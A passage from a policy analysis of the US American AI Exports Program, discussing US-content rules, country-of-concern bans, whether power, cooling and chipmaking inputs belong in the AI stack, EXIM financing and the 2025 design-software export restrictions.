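EXIM treats equipment used in services differently. Tools that an American exporter owns and uses to carry out a services contract do not have to meet the bank's content requirements if the exporter does not sell or transfer them to the customer. Servers in an American-run cloud seem to fit that description. If the Commerce Department adopted the same rule, a consortium could avoid the content test by renting out imported servers instead of selling them.

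Renting can also affect export permission, because the Bureau of Industry and Security now considers who will use a data centre's computing power remotely.

### Which suppliers must join

The largest supplier by value in each layer must join the consortium. This prevents a group from winning designation by including a well-known company while its main supplier remains uncommitted. In the first invented package, the server company accounts for $600 million of the $750 million in Layer 1, so it would have to join, but the networking company could stay outside.

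That assumes the server company gets credit for everything inside its servers. Suppose accelerators from a separate chip company account for $400 million of the $600 million. If the consortium counts only what the server company added, the chip company becomes the largest supplier, with $400 million against the server company's $200 million. The call measures goods by their ex-factory prices, which suggests that the finished server counts as a whole, but it does not specify how to treat parts that another company made.

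The boundary of the layer also matters. If the building counted as hardware and cost $700 million, the largest supplier in Layer 1 would be a construction company. That company would have to join a consortium formed to sell AI, perhaps under an American software company as the anchor member.

For Layers 1, 2 and 5, the proposal must also cover the two largest suppliers outside the consortium after its members. The consortium must identify other subcontractors and local partners where this is necessary to calculate US hardware content, so the content test requires it to look much further down its hardware supply chain than it otherwise would.

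### Suppliers from countries of concern

A consortium may not include a member, subcontractor or local implementation partner from a country of concern. The ban covers all five layers and applies to companies incorporated or headquartered in such a country, as well as companies in which that country's government, companies or nationals have majority ownership or control.

Two law firms disagree about which countries these are. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists only China (with Hong Kong and Macau). The difference will matter little to most AI companies, since China is the only major supplier of computing equipment among these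 countries.

The call also requires a consortium to disclose any Layer 1 product or service that comes from a company from a country of concern, even though such companies are completely banned as members or subcontractors. The disclosure rule probably covers suppliers that are neither. For example, an American server manufacturer might already buy power supplies from a Chinese company for all its products. The Chinese company would have no role in the export package, but its parts would be inside the servers. On this reading, the consortium may use the servers if it discloses the parts. Simpson Thacher accordingly describes the exclusion of Chinese technology as "near total".

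The call does not define "subcontractor", so it is unclear how direct a supplier's role must be before disclosure is no longer enough. A Chinese company that made a special component for one package would be much closer to counting as a subcontractor than one that sold standard cables to a distributor.

The country-of-concern rules and the US-content test also measure different things, so a consortium has to track both where each important part comes from and who owns the company that makes it. A Chinese-owned factory in Ohio could produce US content because it manufactures in the United States, but the consortium would have to disclose its products. An American-owned factory in China would produce foreign content, but its products would need no disclosure under this rule if the company running it was incorporated and based in the United States.

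### National Champion Enterprises

Foreign companies may join a consortium, but normally not as the main supplier of hardware. The exception is for what the International Trade Administration calls a National Champion Enterprise, a foreign company that provides the most value in Layer 1, supplies the AI models in Layer 3, or both. The Commerce Department can approve a package that includes one in exceptional cases if, after consulting other agencies, it decides that the company's participation advances the US national interest. The consortium must request the exception and explain why it is needed.

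Because the exception applies only in the company's home country, a South Korean cloud company could be the main hardware supplier in a package for South Korea, but not in one for Vietnam. The consortium would still need an American anchor member, and a company from a country of concern could not use the exception.

This rule could make the choice of seller important. Suppose a consortium wants to offer servers in Kenya and buys them directly from a Taiwanese manufacturer. If the manufacturer is the largest supplier in Layer 1, the exception does not apply, because Kenya is not the manufacturer's home market. If an American company buys the same servers and supplies them to the consortium, it may count as the largest supplier instead, even though the servers' US content would hardly change. Including a foreign-built data centre in Layer 1 could create the same difficulty, although a local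 construction company would be working in its home market.

National Champion Enterprises, which must be foreign, are unrelated to the American "AI national champions" that appeared in the press in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to name a group of AI companies, possibly including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. IT之家, which relayed the same report, said the aim was to help American AI companies compete for customers abroad.

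## Power, cooling and other data-centre infrastructure

Apart from the computers, most of the equipment in a data centre either supplies electricity or removes heat. The call for proposals names none of this equipment in Layer 1, although "related infrastructure" could cover some of it. Several trade and advisory bodies had asked the Commerce Department in December 2025 to include it by name. Their arguments are much stronger for some types of equipment than for others.

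### From the grid to the chip

Power stations send electricity over long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost in the wires. Transformers at the data centre's substation bring the voltage down. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, divides the supply among parts of the building and cuts off any part that develops a fault. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over almost instantly if the grid fails and usually last a few minutes, which gives the backup generators time to start. More cables and converters carry the power to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers, and then to the chips, which run at about one volt.

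An ordinary rack draws perhaps 10 kilowatts. A rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred American homes. The largest AI data centres need 100 megawatts or more, according to *Strategic Policy Recommendations to Expand US Leadership in Data Center Related Technologies* (2026), a draft letter to the Secretary of Commerce from the Environmental Technologies Trade Advisory Committee (ETTAC), which advises the US government on environmental technology exports. If cooling and other overheads took 8 per cent of the power, as in Google's measurements, 100 megawatts could run about 770 of the Nvidia racks, or 55,000 accelerators.

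ETTAC estimates that connecting a new data centre to its main power supply takes between 18 months and five years. In the meantime, operators can run the site on temporary diesel or gas-turbine generators, and similar machines usually provide emergency backup afterwards. Buyers of large transformers also often wait two years or more for delivery. A country could therefore receive its accelerators well before it has a data centre with the power to run them.

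### Heat, fibre and the building

Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Data centres have traditionally removed this heat by blowing chilled air along the rows of servers. Air carries heat poorly, so at 120 kilowatts per rack manufacturers use liquid instead. In direct-to-chip cooling, a pump pushes liquid through a metal plate on top of the accelerator. The liquid absorbs heat, transfers it to a separate water circuit and returns to the plate. The water circuit carries the heat outdoors, where some sites release it through what are essentially large radiators. Others need chillers (industrial refrigeration machines) or towers that cool the water by evaporating part of it.

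Evaporative towers use a lot of drinking water, and ETTAC estimates that closed liquid loops save millions of gallons a year. The committee also cites market estimates that data centres may need two-phase cooling, in which liquid boils as it passes over the chip, as early as 2030. Boiling the liquid absorbs far more heat than just warming it.

The committee claims that advanced air and liquid cooling can cut a data centre's non-computing energy costs by as much as 90 per cent. The overall saving depends on how much of the centre's energy goes to these overheads. At Google, they already account for only 8 per cent of the energy used to process a prompt, so a 90 per cent cut would save about 7 per cent of the total. An old air-cooled data centre could save much more.

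Data travels within, into and out of a data centre largely on fibre-optic cable. *New Potential Fibers for DC/AI Applications* (Robbins and Ferretti, 2026) estimates that a unit of 72 AI chips needs four times as much fibre as a unit of 32, or about 1.8 times as much per chip, and 16 times as much as an ordinary cloud unit. Robbins and Ferretti work for Corning, which makes the cable, but its customers also seem to need a lot of it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta has committed to pay Corning up to $6 billion through 2030 for fibre for its AI data centres.

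Sales of power and cooling equipment are also large. Data Center Frontier's *Schneider Electric's $2.3 Billion in AI Power and Cooling Deals Sends Message* (2025) covers a single batch of American contracts for one supplier. But this equipment's share of a data centre's cost depends on what the total includes, which should be stated with any figure. In the invented package that illustrated the 51 per cent test, power and cooling equipment cost $200 million. That is 44 per cent of the $450 million spent on power, cooling and the building, but only 17 per cent of the full $1,200 million, which includes servers and networking. A supplier who wants to show how much its products matter will prefer the 44 per cent figure.

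### Who wants it in the stack

The National Foreign Trade Council's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) contains the most detailed list of power and cooling equipment among these requests: uninterruptible power supplies, backup generators, power-distribution equipment, switchgear, ventilation and liquid cooling. The council, an association of American companies that trade and invest abroad, argued that exporting a full stack requires the ability to export every component of a data centre. It is clearly right under the test of need, but so much else passes that test that its argument needs other support.

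Other respondents wanted the stack to include other parts of this infrastructure. ETTAC's *U.S. Environmental Technologies Critical to Successfully Implementing America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends adding environmental technologies, particularly those for water, emissions control and energy management. SEMI, the chipmaking trade association, asked for energy and environmental control systems to be included along with its members' own products. Kennedy (2025), in *America AI Exports Program Comments*, written for a strategic-competition initiative at New York University, argued from the buyer's point of view that countries experience AI as a system that begins with connectivity and power. He therefore wanted "networking" to expressly include fibre backbones, undersea cables and their landing stations. He also wanted the stack to be "energy-aware", with attention to reliable supply and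 running costs.

Manufacturers have a commercial interest in whether their equipment counts as part of the AI stack. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, mentioned the coming exports programme when it announced its new Washington office. Schneider Electric (2025) responded to the AI Action Plan by calling the race for AI "a race for electrons". Neither company asked for a particular definition in these statements, but both clearly want officials to think of electrical equipment as part of AI.

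Industry was not united on including power and cooling, however. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) wanted to widen the stack to include AI-enabled devices and the services through which developers use models, but it treated energy as something to look for in a target market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) also favours a broad stack that includes data centres and AI-enabled devices, but does not mention power supply or cooling. Both groups represent many companies that buy electrical equipment or have nothing to do with it, which may be why neither asked for it to be included.

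### Shortages, shared designs and Chinese competitors

The strongest practical argument for including power and cooling in the stack is that a shortage of power equipment can delay everything else. Data Center Frontier describes power and cooling as constrained assets, and reports that the data-centre owner Digital Realty signed its agreement with Schneider partly to secure critical equipment. If an export programme finances servers without checking that the site has the transformers it needs, the servers may sit unused.

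A shortage is an awkward reason to promote exports, though, because if American factories already sell every transformer they can make, helping a foreign buyer get one sooner makes an American data centre wait longer. Exports would help if they brought orders large and certain enough to pay for new factories. Something similar has happened with fibre, where Fortune reports that Corning is expanding a plant in North Carolina with funding from Meta. Government loans to foreign buyers could have a similar effect if they led to firm long-term orders, but they would do little for a project that needs its transformer next year.

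There is a separate case for including cooling, because manufacturers now design some of it for particular chips. In March 2026, Eaton announced a standard power and cooling design for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. It covers everything from the grid connection to cooling at the chip, in sizes from a few megawatts to hundreds. Eaton says the collaboration should cut construction times "from years to months", though this is a company's promise about its own product. A cooling plate made to fit one accelerator is at least as specific to AI as the server around it, so the programme could hardly include the server and exclude the plate. The case is weaker for equipment further from the chip, such as a rooftop chiller, which could serve almost any large building.

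Respondents also worried that China would supply whatever the United States left out. The National Foreign Trade Council pointed to telecommunications, where American and European companies lost market share in poorer countries that China had targeted for infrastructure investment. Kennedy warned that slow or incomplete American offers would lose to subsidised "turnkey" systems, which a buyer can switch on without assembling the parts. These arguments about complete offers help explain why a buyer might want one supplier for everything, but they do not establish that Washington must include everything in its definition. Neither comment includes figures for Chinese sales of transformers or chillers.

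Whether power equipment counts as part of the stack matters more because the programme bans members, subcontractors and local partners from countries of concern. Suppose a consortium sells a government the servers, models and applications, and the government separately hires a Chinese company to build the substation. The ban does not seem to cover the Chinese company, because it has none of those three roles. If the substation were part of the package, the programme's rules would bar the same company from building it. Leaving power equipment out of the stack may therefore allow in the suppliers the programme is meant to displace.

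A wider definition would force consortia to find other suppliers for more equipment, in a market where buyers already wait years. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm that advises possible applicants, notes that Chinese companies have a significant share of the global hardware supply chain. The National Foreign Trade Council admits that the United States cannot provide every component and that consortia must buy some parts globally. The value of the extra control probably depends on the equipment. Remotely managed power systems could give a hostile supplier a way to shut down the site, while the risk from pipes is less clear.

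### Why it may not belong

The most common objection would be that little of this equipment is specific to AI. Fibre is the clearest example. Broadband Breakfast's *Fiber Suppliers Say They Can Meet BEAD and AI Demand* describes how companies including Corning and Prysmian supply both AI data centres and a $42.45 billion federal programme for rural internet access. Rural providers have worried about getting enough cable. The electrical industry is larger still. Slides from NEMA (2025), the trade association for electrical manufacturers, rank it as the second-largest US exporter of manufactured goods. If every transformer counted as AI technology, a programme meant for AI companies could end up supporting one of the country's biggest industries.

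But the department does not apply the specificity test consistently to the products already in Layer 1. The call names data-centre storage, networking and cloud services, which all have many uses outside AI. An easy way to limit the definition would be to include equipment only if it is going to an AI data centre. A transformer for an AI data centre could then be part of a package, but an identical one for a hospital could not. The consortium would have to show where the equipment was going, which is practical for a transformer but less so for a power station that serves a whole region.

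A second difficulty is that electricity systems are local. Countries differ in grid voltage and frequency, and the company that owns the wires usually decides how and when a data centre connects to them. A pre-set consortium does not need to have a buyer or a site, so it may be unable to say which transformer it would need, even if it can describe its cooling system in detail. CCIA avoided this problem by making robust energy infrastructure a criterion for choosing target markets. Question 13 of the Federal Register notice had already given "existing energy infrastructure" as an example of a factor for assessing those markets.

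That approach favours countries that already have plenty of electricity. It offers less to a country where the grid is the main obstacle to a data centre that American diplomats want for strategic reasons. Kennedy's comments fit such a case better, because he treated energy both as a criterion for choosing markets and as something the package should plan for. Local differences matter less inside the building, since Eaton could hardly offer a standard design if every site needed entirely different equipment. A pre-set consortium could therefore include cooling and UPS systems from the start and leave the substation to an on-demand consortium, which forms around a particular deal.

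A wider definition could also make consortia larger and slower. If the department added a sixth required layer for infrastructure, every consortium would have to include its largest supplier in that layer. If it instead put the equipment in Layer 1, the server or chip company would normally remain the largest supplier, and the transformer maker would not have to join. The paperwork would still grow, because the consortium would have to trace the US content of every item it added. It would be a burden for a small software company leading a consortium to find out where a subcontractor's copper windings came from.

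Finally, support might go to projects that do little for AI exports. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) argue that the programme should concentrate on markets that are strategically important or where obstacles such as financing gaps and regulatory delays stop viable projects. American companies already make many large AI deals abroad without help. The comments discuss regions, but the same reasoning applies to components. If an American data centre can't go ahead because it lacks a substation, supporting the substation would do more for AI exports than arranging another meeting with a minister. If the grid is already adequate, that support would mainly benefit the company selling the electrical equipment.

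The length of the investment is a better reason for caution. A gas-fired power station can run for decades, during which the data centre it supplies may replace its accelerators several times, and the owner might buy Chinese replacements. Dean Ball's worry about Chinese models on subsidised American servers applies more strongly to a subsidised power station, which has even less connection to the software. A lender could set conditions, but probably only for the life of the loan, which the power station could outlast.

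### The compromise of April 2026

The International Trade Administration partly met the requests. It added "related infrastructure" to Layer 1 but left "energy, telecommunications, fiber" and similar items as optional information. The other optional items are evidence of buyer interest, descriptions of local partners, and plans for training workers, all of which help officials judge whether a package could work in a particular country. Listing energy with these items suggests that the department also sees power as a factor in that judgment.

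Pillsbury seems to read the notice the same way. The firm advises applicants to identify the demand and enabling infrastructure in their target markets, which treats infrastructure more as a condition in the country than as a product for sale. Yet an applicant might have to name the company that will build a data centre but could leave out where the electricity will come from.

Optional information may still influence the decision. The department wants packages that are "practically deployable", so a consortium with a credible power plan could look better than one without, though nobody outside the department can tell how much better.

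Deciding which equipment falls on which side is harder. The table compares the call with the programme's website and a list of eligible technologies from the US Export-Import Bank (EXIM).

| Equipment | Call for proposals (April 2026) | Programme website | EXIM's list (as of November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers, storage and networking | Layer 1 | Listed | Listed |
| Cooling | Probably "related infrastructure" | Listed | Listed |
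| Building | Unclear; applicants must explain who will build and run it | Listed, as "data centers" | Unclear; perhaps "data center technologies" |
| UPS, switchgear, backup generators | Unclear; "related infrastructure" or optional "energy" | Not listed | Unclear; perhaps "data center technologies" |
| Power station and grid connection | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |
| Fibre inside the data centre | Probably "networking" | Probably "networking hardware" | Probably "networking equipment" |
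| Long-distance and undersea fibre | Optional | Not listed | Not listed |

The items in the middle rows are the hardest to classify. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) handles energy, so it could fall under the optional clause. But it also sits inside the data centre and protects the servers, so it could equally count as related infrastructure. It would be included in the US-content calculation and the disclosures about countries of concern only if it counted as related infrastructure.

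Fibre is similarly hard to classify where it leaves the building. Cables between racks are networking by any ordinary reading, but the cable that links the data centre to the next city is presumably the "fiber" of the optional clause. Cables between two data centres on the same campus could be either. Kennedy's request would have settled this by counting all of them, but it would also have put undersea cables in a layer that the call describes as AI-optimised hardware.

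By May 2026, after the call, ETTAC had drafted a letter asking the government to designate battery storage as "enabling infrastructure" for data centres and to include it in federal export promotion and financing programmes. The letter requests the same treatment for backup power that is at least as clean as the main supply. In December, the committee had wanted its technologies included in the stack. The new request would separate what belongs in the stack from what can receive support. At present, the call's enabling-infrastructure label does not by itself qualify a technology for support. If it did, a battery maker could get help with exports without joining a consortium that sells language models, and the five layers could stay as they are.

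### What ExportAI will finance

The export bank's rules offer a way to test whether suppliers lose much by being excluded. On 21 May 2026, seven weeks after the call opened, EXIM (2026) launched ExportAI, now called ExportSI, to finance AI exports that the Commerce Department has designated. The bank promised faster deals, simpler paperwork and potentially billions of dollars in finance. According to Nextgov's *Export-Import Bank set to consider framework backing US AI exports* (2026), insurance or repayment guarantees could support shorter deals for products such as cloud systems, while direct loans could support long projects such as building a foreign data centre.

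EXIM's list of eligible technologies follows the five layers closely, but adds "cooling systems, and data center technologies" to the hardware. Liquid cooling is therefore probably eligible, even though Layer 1 does not mention it. A switchgear maker can argue that its product is a data-centre technology. EXIM does not name power stations, grid equipment or long-distance fibre, and they would be hard to fit under that wording.

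A supplier needs more than a place on the list to get the initiative's main financial advantage. EXIM will count some foreign-made content when it decides how much to lend, but only with designation by the Commerce Department. In EXIM's example, this change adds more than $80 million, or about a third, to its support, which implies an increase from roughly $240 million to $320 million.

In a hypothetical order, a foreign buyer wants $100 million of switchgear and UPS systems with 60 per cent US content. The buyer can borrow up to $60 million if the bank lends only against the US content, or up to $80 million if it also counts half of the foreign content. A rival supplier whose equipment is entirely American would gain nothing from the change. The change could matter to many electrical manufacturers, because their industry is also the second-largest US importer of manufactured goods, according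 to NEMA.

It's unclear whether the switchgear in this example would qualify if it appeared only in the optional energy section of a package designated by the Commerce Department. The switchgear is arguably not one of the products or services that the package had to contain, so the bank could treat it as either a designated export or an ordinary one. A short statement from either agency would settle the matter, and suppliers have good reason to ask for one before they agree to have their products included as optional items.

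Ordinary export finance remains available in any case. On 4 May 2026, before ExportAI began, EXIM (2026) gave a deal-of-the-year award for a national data centre in Côte d'Ivoire that the bank was already supporting. Energy has its own, much larger channel. In March, EXIM (2026) announced that its loans were helping to secure deals worth nearly $30 billion in the Indo-Pacific as part of the administration's energy agenda, though the loans themselves may be worth less. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Bringing American Nuclear to the World* also accepts that the bank can provide significant finance for nuclear projects, although the institute wants Congress to make approval easier.

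Exclusion therefore does very little harm to a turbine or reactor maker, since it can apply to the same bank under a different heading. Most cooling companies are already included. Makers of the electrical equipment between the grid and the rack have the most to lose, especially if they rely on imported parts. They can still apply for an ordinary loan, but they may miss out on the easier content rules and the attention of the diplomats who promote designated packages. Lending capacity is probably not the reason to exclude them, since a few hundred million dollars for switchgear would use little of the bank's spare $100 billion. Officials' time is scarcer, and a supplier that joins an existing package would use less of it than one that asks for a separate introduction.

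## Chipmaking equipment, older chips and design software

The machines that made a buyer's accelerators stay in a chip factory, often in Taiwan, and the software used to design the accelerators stays with the chip company. Even an electrical transformer, which has little to do with AI in particular, is installed at the buyer's site. SEMI, the chip-industry association, nevertheless asked the Commerce Department to recognise manufacturing technologies as part of the AI stack.

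The request depends on the difference between a component and an input. A component is part of what the buyer receives or, for a rented cloud service, part of what has to run for the service to work. An input is something a supplier uses to make a component. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the item breaking down the day after the data centre opens. If a power chip on a server's circuit board fails, the server probably stops. A broken etching machine in the chip factory may delay the next order of accelerators, but the doctor's record search still works.

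### How an accelerator comes about

An advanced accelerator contains tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, which is too many to arrange by hand. Engineers write a description of what the chip should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software turns it into a network of circuits. The software then places each transistor and wire, simulates the result to see whether signals arrive on time, and checks the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules. An error missed at this stage can force the company to make the chip again.

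The factory builds the circuits on a thin silicon disc called a wafer. One machine lays down a film of material, a lithography machine prints part of the pattern on it with light, and an etching machine removes what the pattern leaves exposed. The factory repeats steps like these hundreds of times. Other firms often then slice the wafer into individual chips, package them in protective cases and test them, steps that Isaacs (2025) described in Senate testimony for the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA).

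AI moves so much data that an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which SIA (2025) lists among its usual parts. The memory has to sit very close to the processor, usually in the same package, which makes an accelerator harder to package than an ordinary chip.

The server around the accelerator contains many older-generation, or "mature-node", chips, which factories make with larger features and well-established processes. In comments on the AI Diffusion Framework, SIA (2025) named power chips, which regulate the current that reaches the accelerator; input-output controllers, which manage its connections with the rest of the machine; and converters between analogue and digital signals. All of these are components, because the buyer's service would stop working without them.

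### What SEMI asked for

SEMI represents over 3,000 companies, including makers of chips, chipmaking machines and materials, according to its letter to four cabinet secretaries, *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026). It spoke with Commerce officials while preparing its response to the consultation, which it submitted on 13 December 2025. SEMI asked the department to recognise semiconductor manufacturing technologies, mature-node chips, and energy and environmental control systems as "foundational elements" of the stack.

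SEMI's request includes both components and inputs: mature-node chips reach the buyer inside the server, while manufacturing technologies stay in the factory. Energy and environmental controls could be either, since chip factories need very clean air and steady temperatures, and data centres need cooling. SEMI's published summary does not make clear which it meant.

SEMI also wanted the department to judge proposals on national security, competitiveness, commercial viability and infrastructure needs, in line with the conditions of CHIPS for America, the federal subsidy programme for domestic chipmaking. It wanted industry to lead the consortia, with "honest brokers" who could coordinate companies while serving the national interest, and clear rules on intellectual property and regulatory compliance. It also wanted the layers to work as separate but compatible units, and foreign companies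 to be able to take part after vetting.

SEMI also asked for finance, tax incentives, faster licensing and officials to liaise between agencies. It supported strong compliance programmes, cybersecurity and risk-based licensing to stop buyers from misusing or diverting the technology. It urged the government to start the programme quickly, promote American AI abroad and lead work on global standards.

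SIA had made a similar case earlier in the year, without asking for a particular export package. In its Diffusion comments, it credited the whole supply chain, including equipment companies, with making AI systems possible, and concluded that "without semiconductors there is no AI". The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents technology companies, seems to define the stack more narrowly. Oxman (2026), its president, included "tooling and design" in the semiconductor ecosystem when he testified to the House in April. But two months later, Senate testimony by Flynn (2026) gave an ITI definition of the AI stack that describes infrastructure as semiconductors, data centres and energy sources, and names neither chipmaking tools nor design software. The two descriptions are compatible, because the semiconductor ecosystem can include much that the AI stack does not.

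### Counting a machine the buyer never sees

SEMI is right under the test of need, since accelerators cannot be made without etching machines. Problems arise when a consortium has to include the machines in a package and value them.

Suppose the consortium behind the hypothetical $750 million package of servers and networking, which had 42 per cent US content, could also count $200 million of American chipmaking machines with 90 per cent US content. The US share would rise to 52 per cent, as it did with the same value of American cooling and power equipment. But the chipmaking machines would stay in Taiwan and the buyer would receive the same servers as before, even though the package would now pass the 51 per cent test.

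This method would also count the machines twice, because the chip factory already recovers their cost in the price of its chips. The machines account for only a small share of any one accelerator's price. In an invented example, American machines that cost $6 billion and process 1.2 million wafers over their working lives cost $5,000 per wafer. If each wafer yields 50 working accelerators, that is $100 per accelerator, or a third of 1 per cent of a $30,000 price. The department could reasonably give credit for the $100, but doing so would hardly ever change a result.

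Mature-node chips need no such adjustment. The programme's definition of US content includes US inputs, so a power chip from an American factory should already raise a server's share. If the $600 million of servers in the example contained $9 million of foreign-made mature chips, replacing all of them with American ones would raise the package's share only from 42 to about 43 per cent. That would do a little to meet the National Foreign Trade Council's request that the government encourage demand for US-origin chips, including "foundational" (mature-node) ones.

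The industry's export earnings are another argument for inclusion. Chips have been among the top US exports and have run a trade surplus for nearly three decades, according to SIA (2025). But an industry that already exports this well may not need much help from diplomats. In addition, the customers for chipmaking equipment are chip manufacturers, who know which machines they want, and few of the technology ministers whom Kratsios wanted to help are looking to buy it.

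A rule that admitted inputs would also have no clear stopping point. Chipmaking machines need lenses, pumps and gases, and chipmaking needs very pure quartz. In October 2026 the Commerce Department offered the minerals company Sibelco up to $56 million to improve quartz purification, according to Mediafax's Romanian news article *Guvernul SUA va deveni acționar în patru companii private*. The money was part of $389 million for four companies. Mediafax describes the agreements as letters of intent, while Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) calls them final awards. Either way, the support came from a chip research programme, so nobody had to classify quartz as AI technology. SEMI's 2026 letter similarly asked for federal action to speed up domestic memory production during a shortage.

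Mature-node chips are hard to place in the AI stack because so many other products use them. Nearly half of all medical devices contain chips of some kind, and SIA (2025) cites a projection that the chips in an average car will be worth $1,542 by 2029, up from $854 in 2022. In comments on chip imports, the National Association of Manufacturers warned that a tariff covering products made with chips would reach an extremely wide range of manufactured goods (NAM, 2025). The export programme can avoid such broad coverage by counting mature chips inside AI servers but not those sold to carmakers.

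SEMI could fairly object that the programme already admits one input, data labelling, in Layer 2. But a foreign hospital might want a labelling system to adapt a model to its own scans, and would then receive the system as a product. By the same reasoning, the programme could admit chipmaking tools or design software when the buyer itself wants them.

### The design-software restrictions of 2025

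Inputs are a more natural target for export controls because withholding one can stop a foreign company from making the finished product. US export regulations have separate rules for components and inputs, which a webinar by the ESD Alliance (2026), the design-software industry's association within SEMI, covered. Under the "de minimis" rule, the regulations generally apply to a foreign product if more than 25 per cent of it is controlled US content, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations such as Iran. The "foreign direct product" rule depends on how a product was made, so it can cover a chip with no American parts if American technology, software or equipment produced it and it is going to certain users or places.

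In May 2025 the US government restricted exports of design software to put pressure on China. The Bureau of Industry and Security sent letters to the three main suppliers, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens. Cadence's letter, dated 23 May, required a licence for software and technology classified under the control numbers 3D991 and 3E991 whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. According to Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* (2025), Siemens said the government had informed the industry on 23 May. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day.

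The government had often used such letters to restrict sales to particular customers. These letters were unusual, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), because they treated all of China as a diversion risk. Chinese companies could keep using software they had already installed, but suppliers needed a licence to send them updates or patches. The three suppliers held more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025), so most customers had no easy replacement.

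The restrictions lasted less than six weeks. On 2 July the bureau told Synopsys that it had withdrawn them. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Cadence received a similar notice and began restoring its customers' access. The restrictions on Siemens ended too. Tom's Hardware linked the withdrawal to a compromise over Chinese exports of rare earths, a group of metals that many electronic products need. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban looked like a negotiating tactic.

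That reading is persuasive because the letters cited an unacceptable risk of military use, and the software is unlikely to have become much less dangerous between May and July. The episode is therefore good evidence that design software gives Washington bargaining power, but weaker evidence that officials considered all of it a military threat.

Using that power also had drawbacks. While the restrictions were in force, Chinese regulators delayed approval of Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of the software company Ansys, according to Wang in DIGITIMES, citing the Financial Times. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) argues that controls push China to develop its own design tools and eventually weaken American leadership. By August 2026, repeated US restrictions had led the Chinese industry to speed up that work, according to The Straits Times'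 *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations*. If the industry succeeds, future restrictions will have less effect.

Some design software remained controlled after the withdrawal. ESD Alliance's June 2026 webinar listed a separate control on some software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a type used in the newest chips. Exporters also need a licence for any design software covered by the regulations if they know that someone will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China. Controls on named customers can apply even to software that most buyers can get freely. In October 2026 Lambda Research, which sells optical-design software, agreed to pay $2 million to settle 66 alleged violations, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). The case included sales and updates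 to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary.

### Countries that want to design their own chips

When a foreign government wants its own chip designers, the case for promoting exports of design software is stronger than the case for factory equipment. The country would receive the software itself for its engineers to use, and it would not need to build a factory, because one in another country could manufacture their designs. Design software is probably the most exportable of the inputs, but SEMI's published summary does not mention it by name.

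The buyer would still be getting the means to make a chip rather than a working AI service. Its engineers might even design a competitor to the American accelerators in Layer 1. Such a sale may be worth supporting if a partner country would otherwise turn to Chinese technology, but the aim would be closer to industrial cooperation than to the order's goal of spreading American AI.

Under the November 2026 export rule, chip factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized". The Bureau of Industry and Security wants oversight of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), only companies headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of listed countries can qualify as authorized, which excludes Israeli companies. An Israeli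 start-up without approved status could buy American design software with the US government's encouragement, then find that the factory needs a US licence to deliver the chips. A consortium selling design software would need to tell the buyer about the licence requirement before the sale.

China has also begun to treat chip design itself as an export. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them in chip design, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the chip-design controls as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. Exporters already have to register transfers of these technologies while the government decides on the final list.

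Some American design software may fit the five layers as currently worded. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys and OpenAI announced that they would build GPT-Synopsys, a model that automates chip design, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国 AI 实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计*. A program that uses AI to design chips seems close enough to software engineering, an official example for Layer 5, to count under that layer. The supplier could offer it through an on-demand consortium, which needs to cover only the layers in a particular deal. Commerce planned to open applications for these consortia on 30 November, according to The Free Press Journal.

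Design software without AI has no equally obvious place, but that may matter less as suppliers add AI to their existing tools. Synopsys expects its revenue to grow by 15 per cent to $11.15 billion in its 2027 financial year, partly because of such additions. It is also exploring work with Chinese AI labs on a version of its tools for the Chinese market. A package containing that version could not qualify for the programme if a Chinese lab supplied the model, because the lab would be a supplier from a country of concern.

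## Data, models, security and applications

The International Trade Administration judges hardware by where it is made and the other four layers by who owns the supplier. Companies from countries of concern cannot take part in any of these four layers, and a model's owner normally has to be mostly American. A consortium must trace the origin of every part in a server, but it can apply the ownership tests without doing so. However, software is easy to copy, combine and modify, so it is often unclear who supplied a product or which layer it belongs to.

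### Data

Layer 2 consists of "data pipelines and labeling systems". A data pipeline is software that collects data from wherever an organisation keeps it, corrects errors, converts it to a common format and passes it to a model. The hospital's record search needs one to bring together doctors' notes, test results and allergy lists from separate databases. The hospital needs a labelling system only if it wants to adapt the model to its own work, for example by having radiologists mark fractures on old scans.

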